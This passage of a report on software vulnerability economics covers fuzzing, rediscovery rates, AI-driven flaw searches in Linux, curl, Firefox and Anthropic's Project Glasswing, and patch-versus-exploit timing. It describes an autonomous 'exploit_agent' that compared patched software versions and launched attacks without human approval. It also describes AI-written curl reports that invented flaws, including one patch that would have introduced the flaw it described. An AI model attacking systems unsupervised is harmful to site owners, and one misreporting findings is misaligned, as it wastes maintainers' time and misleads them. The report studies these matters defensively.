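Fuzzing had no visible effect on these figures. Fuzzers came into wide use on open-source software around 2016, and Alexopoulos and colleagues expected lifetimes to jump as the tools found old memory errors, and then to fall. In Linux, the lifetimes of memory errors and other flaws instead rose together. Two of the five longest-lived flaws with a known origin were in the kernel's USB drivers and survived for more than 13 years until Google's kernel fuzzer, syzkaller, found them. The same team had already found a batch of USB flaws in 2017 and another in 2019.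 Each improvement let the fuzzer reach flaws that it previously could not. But many of the bugs that syzkaller finds never get a CVE number, so these data omit them.

### Fewer flaws or less searching

Reports of flaws can fall because fewer flaws are left or because fewer people are looking. Ozment and Schechter could not tell which explained the fall in OpenBSD reports, because reports do not record how many people searched, for how long or how well. Rescorla could say only that the total number of reports across all products was fairly stable from 1999 to 2003.

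After the Heartbleed flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL became public in April 2014, many more people began to work on the code. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020) reports that by the end of 2016 developers were making three times as many changes a month as before, had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities, and had made the code much less complex. The number of known flaws rose while the software was getting better, and the paper concludes, much as Böhme does, that this number is a poor guide to security.

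The number of fixes also follows the number of people available to make them. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, looked for the diminishing returns that economists expect, with fixes becoming rarer as flaws run out. In Mozilla, the project that makes Firefox, the number of people committing fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. A drop in fixes is therefore weak evidence that flaws are running out, because the number of people making fixes would fall too.

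Ozment and Schechter thought that the cost of finding a flaw would be a better measure than the number of reports, and that an open market might reveal that cost. If buyers have to pay more for a flaw each year, finding one has probably become harder, however many people are trying. Ozment and Schechter had no such data because the companies buying flaws kept their prices private.

### How often two people find the same flaw

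Rediscovery is easier to observe than depletion, but published rates range from under 1 to over 20 per cent. Ozment, in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), found that Microsoft's security bulletins credited more than one finder just under 8 per cent of the time between 2002 and 2004.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 study by Ablon and Bogart for the research organisation RAND, examined more than 200 zero-day exploits that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016. It measured how many of the underlying flaws had since become public because somebody else had found them. According to CyberScoop, the share was 0.87 per cent after 90 days, 5.7 per cent after a year and 40 per cent after 14 years. The average flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years. About a quarter lasted a decade or longer and another quarter less than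 18 months, as The Intercept reported, and neither severity nor the popularity of the program predicted how long a flaw would last.

If 5.7 per cent of the remaining flaws had become public every year, 56 per cent would have been public after 14 years. The actual figure was 40 per cent, which fits the idea that some flaws are much harder to find than others, so the easy ones are found first. The collection is too small to support a firm conclusion.

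In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris studied more than 2,600 flaws from software makers' public records. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if two different parties had reported it.

| Study | What counts as rediscovery | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ozment | A Microsoft bulletin credits more than one finder | Just under 8% |
| Ablon and Bogart | A secretly held flaw becomes public through somebody else | 5.7% in one year, 40% in 14 years |
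| Herr and colleagues | Two parties report the flaw to its maker | Chrome 10.8%, Firefox 14%, Android 21.9%, all 12.7% |

The studies covered very different flaws. People in RAND's private group chose flaws that they could turn into working exploits, and they had good reason to prefer ones that others would miss. The browser and phone makers received whatever outsiders and their own fuzzers found, including many easy flaws. The flaws were also open to rediscovery for different lengths of time. Those in RAND's collection stayed open for years, whereas a flaw reported to Google is soon fixed, after which there is little reason to report it again. More than 60 per cent of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first disclosure. Herr's rate might therefore have been higher if the flaws had stayed unfixed.

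Rediscovery rates also depend on how duplicates are counted. Herr and colleagues published higher rates in July 2017 and revised them in October. Many reports marked as duplicates in Chrome's bug database had been generated automatically by Google's own fuzzing system or filed twice by one person. After Herr and colleagues checked the records by hand and counted only duplicates from separate finders, the rates for Chrome and Firefox each fell by about three percentage points. In July they had also suggested that rediscovery of flaws kept secret by the US government might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year, but they removed that calculation from the revised version.

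Neither study observed attackers directly. Critics of government secrecy want to know how often a foreign agency finds a flaw that the US government is keeping secret, and keeps it secret too. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* pointed out that RAND instead measured how often flaws become public. Herr and colleagues found limited evidence about one agency's stock in attack tools that a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published in 2017, which apparently came from the US National Security Agency. One of the five serious flaws in the leak had already been used in attacks by others and fixed. Herr and colleagues warned against reading much into that 20 per cent.

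In Rescorla's formula, p covers the whole remaining life of a flaw, so the closest match among these rates is RAND's 14-year figure of 40 per cent. At that rate, reporting a flaw is worthwhile only if secret use would do more than one and a half times as much damage as public use. At Herr's 12.7 per cent, it would have to do almost seven times as much. The case for silence depends on a high public cost, which Rescorla blamed on slow patching. If automatic updates cut the public cost in the earlier example from £10 million to £1 million, and the private cost stays at £2 million, reporting is worthwhile when p is above one third, so 40 per cent is enough. The same rediscovery rate can therefore favour searching for flaws in software that updates itself but count against it in software that people patch slowly.

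### Android and the supply of new flaws

Google's Android phone system offers the best evidence of what happens when developers add fewer flaws, rather than remove them faster. Most of Android's serious flaws used to be memory-safety errors, such as buffer overflows or the use of memory after the program has freed it. The languages C and C++ allow these errors, whereas the Rust compiler rejects most code that could contain them. From about 2019, Google's developers wrote a growing share of new code in Rust and other memory-safe languages, and left most of the old code as it was.

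Memory-safety errors made up 76 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019, 35 per cent in 2022 and 24 per cent in 2024, according to Google's reports. The yearly number of memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022. In November 2025 Google announced that their share had dropped below 20 per cent for the first time.

The exponential lifetimes that Alexopoulos and colleagues measured explain most of why the number fell so far while millions of lines of C and C++ remained in use. With an average lifetime of 1,501 days, only about 30 per cent of the flaws in a piece of code are still there after five years, so most flaws are in recent code. The project that gains 100 flaws a year, each lasting four years on average, has 400 at any time. If its developers stop adding flaws of this kind and testers carry on as before, about 115 are left after five years. If developers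 go on adding 100 a year, testers would have to find flaws about three and a half times as fast to keep the number that low.

Testers are still necessary. In this example, nearly 300 old flaws disappear only because somebody finds and fixes them. If everyone stopped searching, the 400 would stay in the code until developers happened to rewrite it. Memory-safe languages make the searching worthwhile because new flaws no longer replace the ones that are fixed.

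Less searching probably does not explain Android's figures, since it should have reduced reports of every kind of flaw and left the shares roughly the same. Google also increased fuzzing and improved defences against memory errors in those years, among other changes, so the languages may not account for all of the improvement. The company was also reporting on its own policy. Its 2025 announcement claimed that Android's Rust code had about a thousand times fewer memory-safety flaws per line than its C and C++ code. That figure is probably too high, because much of the Rust code was new and testers had had less time to find its flaws. Even a hundredfold difference would be far more than anyone has achieved by searching. The advantage does not extend to flaws in a program's logic, such as a missing check on who may read a file, which a programmer can write in any language.

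### The Linux kernel in 2026

In 2026 searches for flaws in the Linux kernel suddenly increased, as people used AI systems to examine its code and reported what they found. In May Linus Torvalds, who created the kernel and leads its development, complained of "enormous duplication" in these AI-generated reports. Maintainers waste time on duplicates because they must read each report to see that it repeats an earlier one. But duplicates are also evidence that different people find the same flaws. If several strangers with similar tools report the same flaw, an attacker with those tools could presumably find it too, so fixing it is worth more than it would be if flaws were found in random order, as Rescorla assumed.

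The duplicates cannot be compared directly with Herr's 12.7 per cent, because people who give the same model the same code are hardly independent, and Herr and colleagues excluded duplicates that came from a single source. This lack of independence also means that heavy overlap does not show that few flaws are left. The calculation from two testers' lists, which Anderson tried on his textbook, would give a low number of remaining flaws, but it would cover only the kind that these tools can find. The USB drivers also looked well tested until syzkaller improved.

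Later in the year a maintainer of BPF, a part of the kernel that lets users run small checked programs inside it, reported that fixes there were now outpacing new bug reports. Torvalds said that most other areas of the kernel had not yet reached that point. When fixes outpace reports, the queue of known bugs gets shorter, whatever is happening to the bugs that nobody has found. For the whole stock to be shrinking, new reports would also have to become rarer while people kept searching at least as hard. BPF is a better place to look for that than OpenBSD was in 2005, because searching has clearly increased.

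## Case reports of programmes that search all the time

Linux maintainers had to read and answer a flood of new reports in 2026, and in BPF they had begun to catch up. After a flaw is found, somebody has to check the report, judge how serious the flaw is, write a patch and publish it. Whether a project catches up depends on these steps. Five programmes have left enough records to follow flaws through them: Google's OSS-Fuzz, the bug bounties for web browsers, Mozilla's AI search of Firefox, the curl project, and Project Glasswing, run by the AI developer Anthropic.

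### OSS-Fuzz

Google started OSS-Fuzz in December 2016, two and a half years after Heartbleed, to run fuzzers on open-source software all the time and free of charge. It works in six steps:

1. A project's maintainers, or a volunteer, write one or more fuzz targets (harnesses like those in the AI Cyber Challenge), each for one part of the software, such as the function that decodes an image. They send Google the targets with build instructions and an address for reports.
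2. Google's machines regularly fetch the latest code and build it with sanitizers, which are checks that stop the program as soon as it does something forbidden, such as reading past the end of a buffer. Without them, many memory errors would do no visible harm and the fuzzer would miss them.
3. Several fuzzers run the program on a large cluster of machines. They keep every input that reached new code, so each day's search starts where the last one stopped.
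4. When the program fails, Google's software groups the failure with similar ones and shrinks the input to a small version that still causes it. It also tries older builds to find the change that introduced the flaw.
5. The software files a private report and e-mails the maintainers. The report becomes public after 90 days, or earlier if the maintainers release a fix. They can get two more weeks if a fix is nearly ready.
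6. The software keeps running the failing input against new builds, and closes the report once the failure stops.

By May 2025, according to Google, OSS-Fuzz had helped to find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs in 1,000 projects.

An OSS-Fuzz report comes with an input that makes the program fail, so maintainers seldom have to ask whether the bug is real, but they still have to decide whether it matters for security. Ding and Le Goues (2021) studied 23,907 of these bugs in 316 projects and found that developers often fixed them quickly but rarely requested a CVE number, even for vulnerabilities. Failures that appeared only on some runs caused trouble, as did timeouts and out-of-memory errors. Reports also came in bursts, for instance when a new fuzz target reached code that nobody had tested before.

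The check in the sixth step covers only one input, but the fuzzers keep running after the patch and will often find the flaw again if it remains.

OSS-Fuzz can find vulnerabilities only in code that its fuzz targets reach. In November 2024 Google reported that targets written by language models had uncovered 26 new vulnerabilities. One was in OpenSSL, the software that had contained Heartbleed. The flaw had probably been there for twenty years, and Google thought that the existing human-written targets could not have reached it. Eight years of fuzzing had therefore provided no evidence about whether that code was secure.

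OSS-Fuzz also relies on the honesty of the people who maintain the software. In 2023 someone who had become a maintainer of the compression library xz asked Google to switch off one feature in the builds used for fuzzing, and Google agreed. The same person later released versions of xz containing a back door that used this feature. Google had no reason to doubt a maintainer's request, though the fuzzers might well have missed the back door even with the feature switched on.

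### Bug bounties and new searchers

Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*, examined three years of the bounties for Chrome and Firefox.

| | Chrome | Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| Total paid | About $580,000 | About $570,000 |
| Rewards | 501 | 190 |
| Average reward | About $1,160 | $3,000 |
| Share of the fixed flaws in security advisories | 28% | 24% |

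The Chrome and Firefox reward programmes each cost less than $200,000 a year, which Finifter and colleagues judged to be good value compared with hiring full-time researchers. That sum excludes the staff who read the reports, an omission that mattered little in 2013 but became important later. Chrome paid small sums for most flaws and large ones for a few, whereas Firefox paid a flat rate. Chrome received reports of more than twice as many flaws for the same money, though other differences between the browsers could explain this. Most people rewarded by either programme received only one reward.

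*Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2017) offers an explanation for why searchers leave. It studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a company that runs bounties for others, and found that a searcher's chance of finding another flaw in the same product falls quickly with each one she finds. Suppose she has a 50 per cent chance of finding a first flaw in a month's work, then 25 per cent for a second and 12.5 per cent for a third. At $2,000 a flaw, her expected earnings are $1,000 for the first month, $500 for the second and $250 for the third. To keep her, the company would have to double the reward each time. It is easier for her to move to a newly opened programme, where the easy flaws have not yet been found.

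The company therefore constantly needs new people, who help because they bring different methods. Similarly, every run in the fuzzing experiments found the same easy flaws, while the rare ones varied from run to run. But a larger crowd also produces more duplicates, and a programme usually pays only the first person to report a flaw, so each newcomer lowers what the others can expect to earn.

Google reports that in 2024 it paid $3.4 million for 337 valid reports of separate security bugs in Chrome, or about $10,000 each, almost nine times the average in 2013. Ozment and Schechter had hoped that prices would show whether flaws were becoming harder to find. The rise fits the idea that they are, but it is weak evidence because Google sets the prices itself. It may have raised them to compete with other buyers or to attract people who can write a complete exploit.

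### Firefox in 2026

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that Anthropic had then released only to selected organisations. This was more than ten times as many as Mozilla had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. In April VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, had listed the public CVE records credited to Anthropic's researchers. They included 22 Firefox flaws published on 24 February, about a twelfth of the number found in Firefox 150.

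Mozilla built this search on its existing fuzzing system, which probably saved much of the work of checking. A language model that reads code can report a possible flaw without being able to show that it exists. A fuzzing system already has builds with sanitizers, machines to run them on and a way of recording failures. If the model writes an input that should trigger the flaw, the system can run it, and the developers need not look at reports that the run does not confirm.

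Mozilla also employs the people who write the fixes, and they know the code. Businesses using Anthropic's Claude Security tool on their own code patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, far more than volunteers had patched in open-source projects in a longer time. Anthropic said the main reason was that the businesses' own employees, who know the code, wrote the fixes.

The 271 figure counts only fixes, not the suspected flaws that Mozilla's engineers investigated and rejected. The fixes made Firefox safer, but they also show that after two decades of bounties and many years of fuzzing, the browser still had at least 271 flaws that a better tool could find. Only searching later releases equally hard can show whether the number of remaining flaws is falling.

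### curl

curl is a program and code library for transferring data over the internet, and Daniel Stenberg, who leads its development, estimates that there are about thirty billion copies in use. A small team maintains it. Stenberg followed the flood of reports on his blog throughout 2026, from *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) to *Scrutinize our assessments* and *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

The project paid for reports from April 2019 until the end of January 2026. In that time, outsiders found 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and earned more than $100,000. In the early years, more than 15 per cent of reports described a confirmed vulnerability, but from 2025 the share was below 5 per cent. Many of the new reports were AI-written accounts of flaws that did not exist. If a report takes three hours to check, the team spent 20 hours for each confirmed flaw at 15 per cent and at least 60 hours at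 5 per cent. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *Daniel's week* that seven reports arrived within sixteen hours during one week in January, and that the team concluded none of them identified a vulnerability. Some described real bugs, however, so the team could not simply discard them.

Stenberg suspected that the reward was a large part of the problem, because people could send in nonsense for free and might get paid. But reports to similar projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, had stayed flat or fallen slightly over the same year, and he could not explain why curl attracted so many more.

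The number of reports fell after the bounty ended, then rose again. Stenberg wrote that by the spring invented flaws had practically disappeared, and the difficulty was now "high volume, high quality". People with capable AI tools were sending hundreds of reports for no money, and most were accurate. Accurate reports were harder to deal with than invented ones because they usually require a fix. In July the team stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month so that its members could rest, except from customers with paid support contracts.

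On 15 September, an Anthropic researcher using the company's new scanner for open-source software reported a serious flaw to the curl team. In some uploads, curl could keep using memory after freeing it, so a malicious server could put its own data there and make curl run it. The team confirmed the flaw within hours. It shortened the time between two releases from eight weeks to six instead of rushing out a separate fix, because it feared making new mistakes under pressure. If the previous release came out on 2 September as planned, users could install the fix about a month after the report. Stenberg called the flaw one of the worst in curl in a long time, but thought a successful attack unlikely because many conditions had to hold at once.

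A scan of curl's code in May with the same company's Mythos model had found no memory-safety vulnerabilities. It listed five other vulnerabilities as "confirmed", but after several hours of work the curl team accepted only one, of low severity. Three of the rest described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and one was an ordinary bug. By then, other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes over eight to ten months, and Stenberg thought new bugs were slowly becoming harder to find. The May scan missed the flaw reported in September, unless a later change introduced it.

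#### Reports in public

Since 26 October the project has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, and has kept only the serious ones private. Over 90 per cent of the reports in recent years were below high severity. Stenberg hoped that other people would help judge the reports and check the fixes. Researchers were already running AI tools over the published fixes after every release to look for similar mistakes or incomplete repairs. With public reports, they could do this before the release.

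This choice leaves the lesser flaws exposed for longer, since attackers can read the reports too. Stenberg accepted this because the flaws were not terrible and the maintainers were close to their limit. libxml2, a library for reading XML files, had made the same choice before curl. In June 2025 its volunteer maintainer announced that he would treat security reports like any other bug report, because handling them in secret took too much of his time.

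Ignoring minor flaws would not have worked either. If curl refuses to issue a CVE number, the reporter can appeal to MITRE, the organisation that runs the catalogue. One dispute lasted from February to June 2026, and curl had to explain its reasons three times before MITRE agreed. A CVE also creates work for security teams at the many organisations that use curl, because they must decide whether to update.

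On 5 November Anthropic's scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one e-mail, after the project had asked to take part. Stenberg reported that the team judged five to be vulnerabilities, all of low severity, 36 to be ordinary bugs and three not to be bugs at all. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its proposed patch would have introduced the flaw it described. Only 11 per cent of the reports correctly claimed a vulnerability, but 41 of the 45, or 91 per cent, pointed to something worth fixing. The project had fixed or otherwise dealt with 30 of those 41 problems when Stenberg wrote. It had recently raised its threshold for calling a flaw a vulnerability, so the 11 per cent would have been somewhat higher a year earlier.

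The problems were also more theoretical than the ones users run into and report. Stenberg considered leaving the programme if the findings stayed this trivial. He thought that if curl had not asked for the scan, somebody else would probably have found the same flaws and reported them one by one.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic began Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, giving selected companies and open-source projects access to Mythos. Anthropic also scanned open-source software with its own models, and it tracks what happens to the flaws from those scans on a public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). The figures for 22 May come from Anthropic's report of that date and from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a mailing-list message in which an Oracle engineer copied the dashboard's summary.

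| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Of these, reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Anthropic reports candidate flaws to maintainers by two routes. On the first, six outside security firms check the candidates, reproduce each flaw and write a report for the maintainers. By November the firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and judged 6,009 (94.2 per cent) valid. Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of these to maintainers. Some of the rest were already known, and others were waiting because Anthropic and the firms lacked the capacity to report them. On the second route, Anthropic sends candidates to the maintainers without this check, often because the maintainers asked for them.

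Between May and November, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and issued about three patches a day. The number of reported flaws without a known patch therefore tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,500. Some of these reports are mistaken or describe something the maintainers do not intend to change, so the real backlog is smaller.

#### Why patching lags

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons why maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 flaws rated high or critical that it had reported. Most of the reports were recent, and its policy gives maintainers 90 days. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic's count missed some patches. The reports were also adding to the work of maintainers who already had too much to do, and several had asked Anthropic to slow down. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average.

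The first reason no longer explains much, because the 90 days for everything reported by 22 May ended in August. Even if all 629 patches counted by November had been for those reports, they would cover only 39 per cent of the reports. The second reason may still hold, and nobody outside Anthropic can say how many patches it has missed. The third fits what happened at curl, Linux and libxml2.

On 8 October, Anthropic called itself "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). It then opened its scanner to any open-source project that applied. The service is modelled on Google's OSS-Fuzz, and maintainers who join check the findings themselves. This removes the delay at the outside firms but moves the work to the maintainers, who were already the slower part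 of the process.

In June, Garrity (2026) of VulnCheck estimated in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to report all its candidate flaws at its early pace. At the pace since May, reporting the candidates that remained in November would take more than four years, though many would be ruled out when checked. Other people may find the same flaws in the meantime. In September, Garrity (2026) wrote in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that maintainers had released patches for 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them.

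#### VulnCheck's criticism

In November VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) called the results "a staggering failure". It counted 217 fixed flaws among 37,966 findings and only 15 more fixes since September. It could credit 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5 per cent of all those published in the year, and attackers had used only two of them.

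Anthropic's two records give different counts of fixes. VulnCheck took its 217 from the ledger, which lists the status of each flaw. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, pointed out that the dashboard shows 629 because it also includes fixes by maintainers who never replied to Anthropic's report. The dashboard count rose by 208 between September and November, from 421 to 629. Garrity had noticed the mismatch in September and suspected careless record-keeping. Anthropic finds many of the unannounced patches by searching with its own model, Claude, so outsiders can't easily check the larger number.

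VulnCheck also wrote that 7,349 findings had become public. These are entries in the ledger, where Anthropic publishes only a hash for each flaw it has not yet reported. The hash is a short string computed from the flaw's details, which lets anyone confirm later that Anthropic did not alter them. After Anthropic reports a flaw, the name of the project stays secret until the disclosure period ends. Schneier on Security objected to this secrecy in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* and called the data "fishy" because so few of the flaws had a patch. Publishing the details earlier would help critics, but it would also help attackers.

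The criticism of the 94.2 per cent is stronger. That rate covers about a sixth of the candidates, and the firms reviewed the apparently serious ones first, so it cannot be extended to the rest. Anthropic counts a flaw as valid if one of the firms judged it real, even when somebody had already reported it or the maintainers did not plan to fix it. Such rates can vary widely with the definition. At curl, where no outside firm had checked the reports, 91 per cent described a real problem and 11 per cent described a vulnerability. Severity ratings also vary with who assigns them. According to Garrity, among the flaws that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical and the maintainers 51.3 per cent.

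The ledger also listed two duplicates in September and about 1,660 in November. VulnCheck took this as a sign that others were rediscovering the flaws while Anthropic held on to them, but so large a rise in two months looks partly like a change in how Anthropic kept its records. Some of the duplicates may also be Anthropic's own models finding the same flaw twice. Herr and colleagues had to lower their rediscovery rates for a similar reason.

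The low count of two exploited CVEs could mean that attackers have little use for these flaws, as VulnCheck suggests, or that the search found flaws before attackers did and got them fixed. The comparison with all CVEs is also hard to interpret, because Mozilla often groups many memory errors found by its own staff under a single CVE number, and a project partner that fixes its own product may never mention Anthropic.

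Both sides have a commercial interest. Anthropic reports on its own models, and in October it told the press that its partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* notes that the figure came from a survey of a limited number of partners, and outsiders cannot check it. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ends some of its posts on Glasswing with an invitation to try its products. Cornelißen runs his own AI search, which by his count has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, each with a reproducible demonstration, and 80 per cent of them now have a fix.

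### Who does the checking

The programmes differ widely in how many of their reports were valid and how many led to a fix.

| Programme | Valid reports | Fixes | What held it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz | Nearly all show a real failure | Over 13,000 vulnerabilities by May 2025 | Code that no fuzz target reaches |
| Browser bounties | Only rewarded reports counted | 24% to 28% of fixed flaws in advisories | Searchers leave when flaws become harder to find |
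| Firefox, 2026 | Only fixes counted | 271 for one release | Staff time, presumably |
| curl, November 2026 | 5 of 45 as vulnerabilities, 41 as problems | 30 of 41 problems dealt with | A small team of maintainers |
| Glasswing, open source | 94% of those reviewed | 629 of 5,087 reported | Outside reviewers, then maintainers |

The programmes differ mainly in who checks the reports and writes the fixes. Mozilla did both itself for its AI search, and OSS-Fuzz automates much of the checking. In Glasswing, a company with a great deal of computing power finds the vulnerabilities and volunteers often have to fix them, so the number of reports can grow almost without limit and outpace the fixes. Haste also threatens the fourth condition, sound fixes, which is why the curl team brought its release forward by only two weeks after the serious report in September.

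An extra search helps such a project only if it also makes fixing easier. A tested patch or a small demonstration of the flaw makes it easier, while a report of several hundred lines makes it harder. A finder can also hold back trivial findings. If maintainers can fix ten flaws a month and receive forty reports, choosing the ten that attackers are most likely to find helps more than finding another forty.

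The five programmes are too few and too atypical to support general claims. OSS-Fuzz takes projects that matter to many people and have somebody willing to write the fuzz targets. curl asked for its scan and is better run than most software of its size. Companies have more reason to publish a successful search than one they abandoned. A count of fixes also does not show whether users installed them.

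None of these programmes has a comparison group either. To learn whether the searching prevented attacks, researchers would need to compare the searched software with similar software that nobody searched. Anthropic could make this comparison with fairly little extra work if more projects apply for its scanner than it can handle. It could choose at random which projects to scan first and, after a year, count the serious flaws other people had found in each group. Fewer in the scanned group would be evidence that scanning had removed flaws that others, including attackers, would otherwise have found.

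## Field data on the race between installing fixes and attacks

Publishing a fix starts a race between owners, who have to install it, and attackers, who can use it to find the flaw. Several organisations measure one side or the other, and their results seem to contradict each other because they count different things.

### What a fix gives away

When a software maker publishes a fix, anyone can compare the new version with the old one, and the changed lines tend to reveal the flaw. Security people call such a flaw an n-day, and it stays open on every machine that lacks the fix. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*, Google's researchers explained in November 2026 why attackers find AI more useful for n-days than for zero-days. Finding a zero-day means searching a whole program, whereas for an n-day the AI mainly has to read two versions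 of the code and the maker's notes.

*Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitraş, 2012) measured how attacks change when a flaw becomes public. Using the antivirus company Symantec's records of files that appeared on 11 million computers, the researchers checked whether files known to exploit particular flaws had appeared before those flaws were disclosed. Attackers had secretly used 18 of the flaws, for 312 days on average and mostly against few computers. After disclosure, the number of attacks grew by a factor of between two and 100,000.

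These are the private and public costs in Rescorla's formula, and the size of the increase supports his worry about disclosure. But an attack that antivirus software records may well have failed, and many of the later attacks presumably hit machines that already had the fix. Attackers also knew about the 18 flaws before disclosure, so withholding them would have left the victims of those secret attacks exposed for longer.

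Comparing software versions from before and after a security fix used to take skilled people a lot of time. In the same November report, Google described a program it calls exploit_agent, found on a server left open to the internet. The program ran around the clock, compared versions of popular website software, wrote attacks based on the fixes and launched them at sites that still ran the old version. No person approved the individual attacks. Such tools generate a lot of conspicuous activity, which helps investigators, and their language models sometimes produce false details or even targets that don't exist.

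### How long attackers take

Published times to exploit run from hours to months. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports the figures below from VulnCheck and the security company CrowdStrike. Tom's Hardware's *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day* (2026) reports the figure from the Zero Day Clock, a website created by Sergej Epp of the security company Sysdig. Mandiant, which belongs to Google and investigates break-ins, published its average in 2024.

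| Source | When the clock starts | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | Publication of the CVE | Exploited flaws | Median of 120 days in 2025 and 80 in the first half of 2026 |
| Mandiant | Release of the patch | Flaws exploited in 2023 | Average of 5 days |
| CrowdStrike | Publication of exploit code | Attacks for which such code was public | 88% began within 48 hours |
| Zero Day Clock | Disclosure of the flaw | Disclosed flaws with known exploitation, including zero-days | Average of just over a day in 2026 |

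These results can all be correct. Suppose a maker discloses a flaw on 1 March, somebody publishes exploit code on 20 May, and the first attack comes on 21 May. VulnCheck would record 81 days and CrowdStrike one day. CrowdStrike's figure also leaves out flaws for which nobody published exploit code, and attackers may take much longer to exploit those.

The Zero Day Clock is the most alarming of the four, partly because zero-days made up 73.2 per cent of its cases. Attackers had already used those flaws by the day of disclosure, which pulls the average time from disclosure to exploitation towards zero. The average for recently disclosed flaws is also low because some attacks have not happened yet. If attackers eventually exploit ten of the flaws disclosed in a year, five on the day of disclosure, three after 30 days and two after two years, the average is 155 days. An average calculated six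 months after disclosure would miss the last two flaws and come out at 11 days, although attackers' behaviour had not changed.

On the Zero Day Clock's curves, attackers used every exploited flaw of 2026 within six weeks, but took longer for about a quarter of those of 2025. If the site sorts flaws by year of disclosure, as the curves suggest, part of the fall in time to attack, from nearly a year in 2021 to a day in 2026, arises because slower attacks on recent flaws have not happened yet. The drop in VulnCheck's median is easier to believe, since a few missing slow cases move a median less than an average, but it could contain some of the same bias.

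Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) counts exploited flaws month by month. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026), attackers exploited an average of 10.5 flaws a month in 2025 and 18 a month from January to August 2026. The zero-days among them rose from eight to 11 a month. Subtracting these leaves 2.5 n-days a month in 2025 and seven in 2026, so the number of exploited flaws that already had a fix nearly tripled. Much of the rise in zero-days came from August, which had 22, while the other seven months averaged between nine and ten.

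Google thought attackers might be using AI more to study patches than to find new flaws. The numbers are small, though, and its researchers warned in ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) that a vendor's release schedule or a single campaign can shift a month's count. By the same count, about 60 per cent of the exploited flaws were zero-days, whose first victims could not have protected themselves by patching faster.

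### How long owners take

The 2024 edition of Verizon's yearly report on data breaches estimated that system owners took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws in the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. The 2025 edition looked at flaws in firewalls and similar devices at the edge of a network. Owners had completely fixed only 54 per cent of these over the year, and took a median of 32 days to do so.

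Synack, a company that sells security testing, reported that the average time to fix a flaw fell by about 47 per cent in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours* (2026). Organisations that pay for continuous testing probably patch faster than most. The average also leaves out flaws that nobody fixes, so it can fall while neglected machines remain unpatched.

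The disagreement about attackers matters because faster patching helps most against slow ones. If half of the remaining vulnerable machines get the fix every 32 days, 18 per cent are still vulnerable when attacks start after 80 days, and 96 per cent when they start after two. If half get the fix every week instead, almost none are vulnerable after 80 days, but 82 per cent still are after two. Against attackers who start within two days, owners would have to patch within hours. Guidance issued by India's cybersecurity agency in May 2026 tells organisations to fix flaws that attackers are already using, on systems facing the internet, "within 12 hours where feasible".

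Some machines never get a fix. When attackers disrupted refrigeration in French supermarkets in October 2026, the manufacturer Danfoss said that most of the systems that failed were older models that no longer received patches.

### PHP from discovery to attack

About 70 per cent of websites run on the programming language PHP. In October 2026 its developers fixed two critical flaws, known together as PHP2Shell, that let an attacker without a password take over a web server. Their timeline is unusually well documented. The dates of discovery come from Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) and @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない？* (2026), and most of the October times come from the PHP Foundation's account in Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026). Richter's *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP, Running on 70% of All Websites* (2026)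 quotes Amazon and Cloudflare on what they saw on their networks.

| Date (times in UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | A developer working for the PHP Foundation notices signs of the underlying problem |
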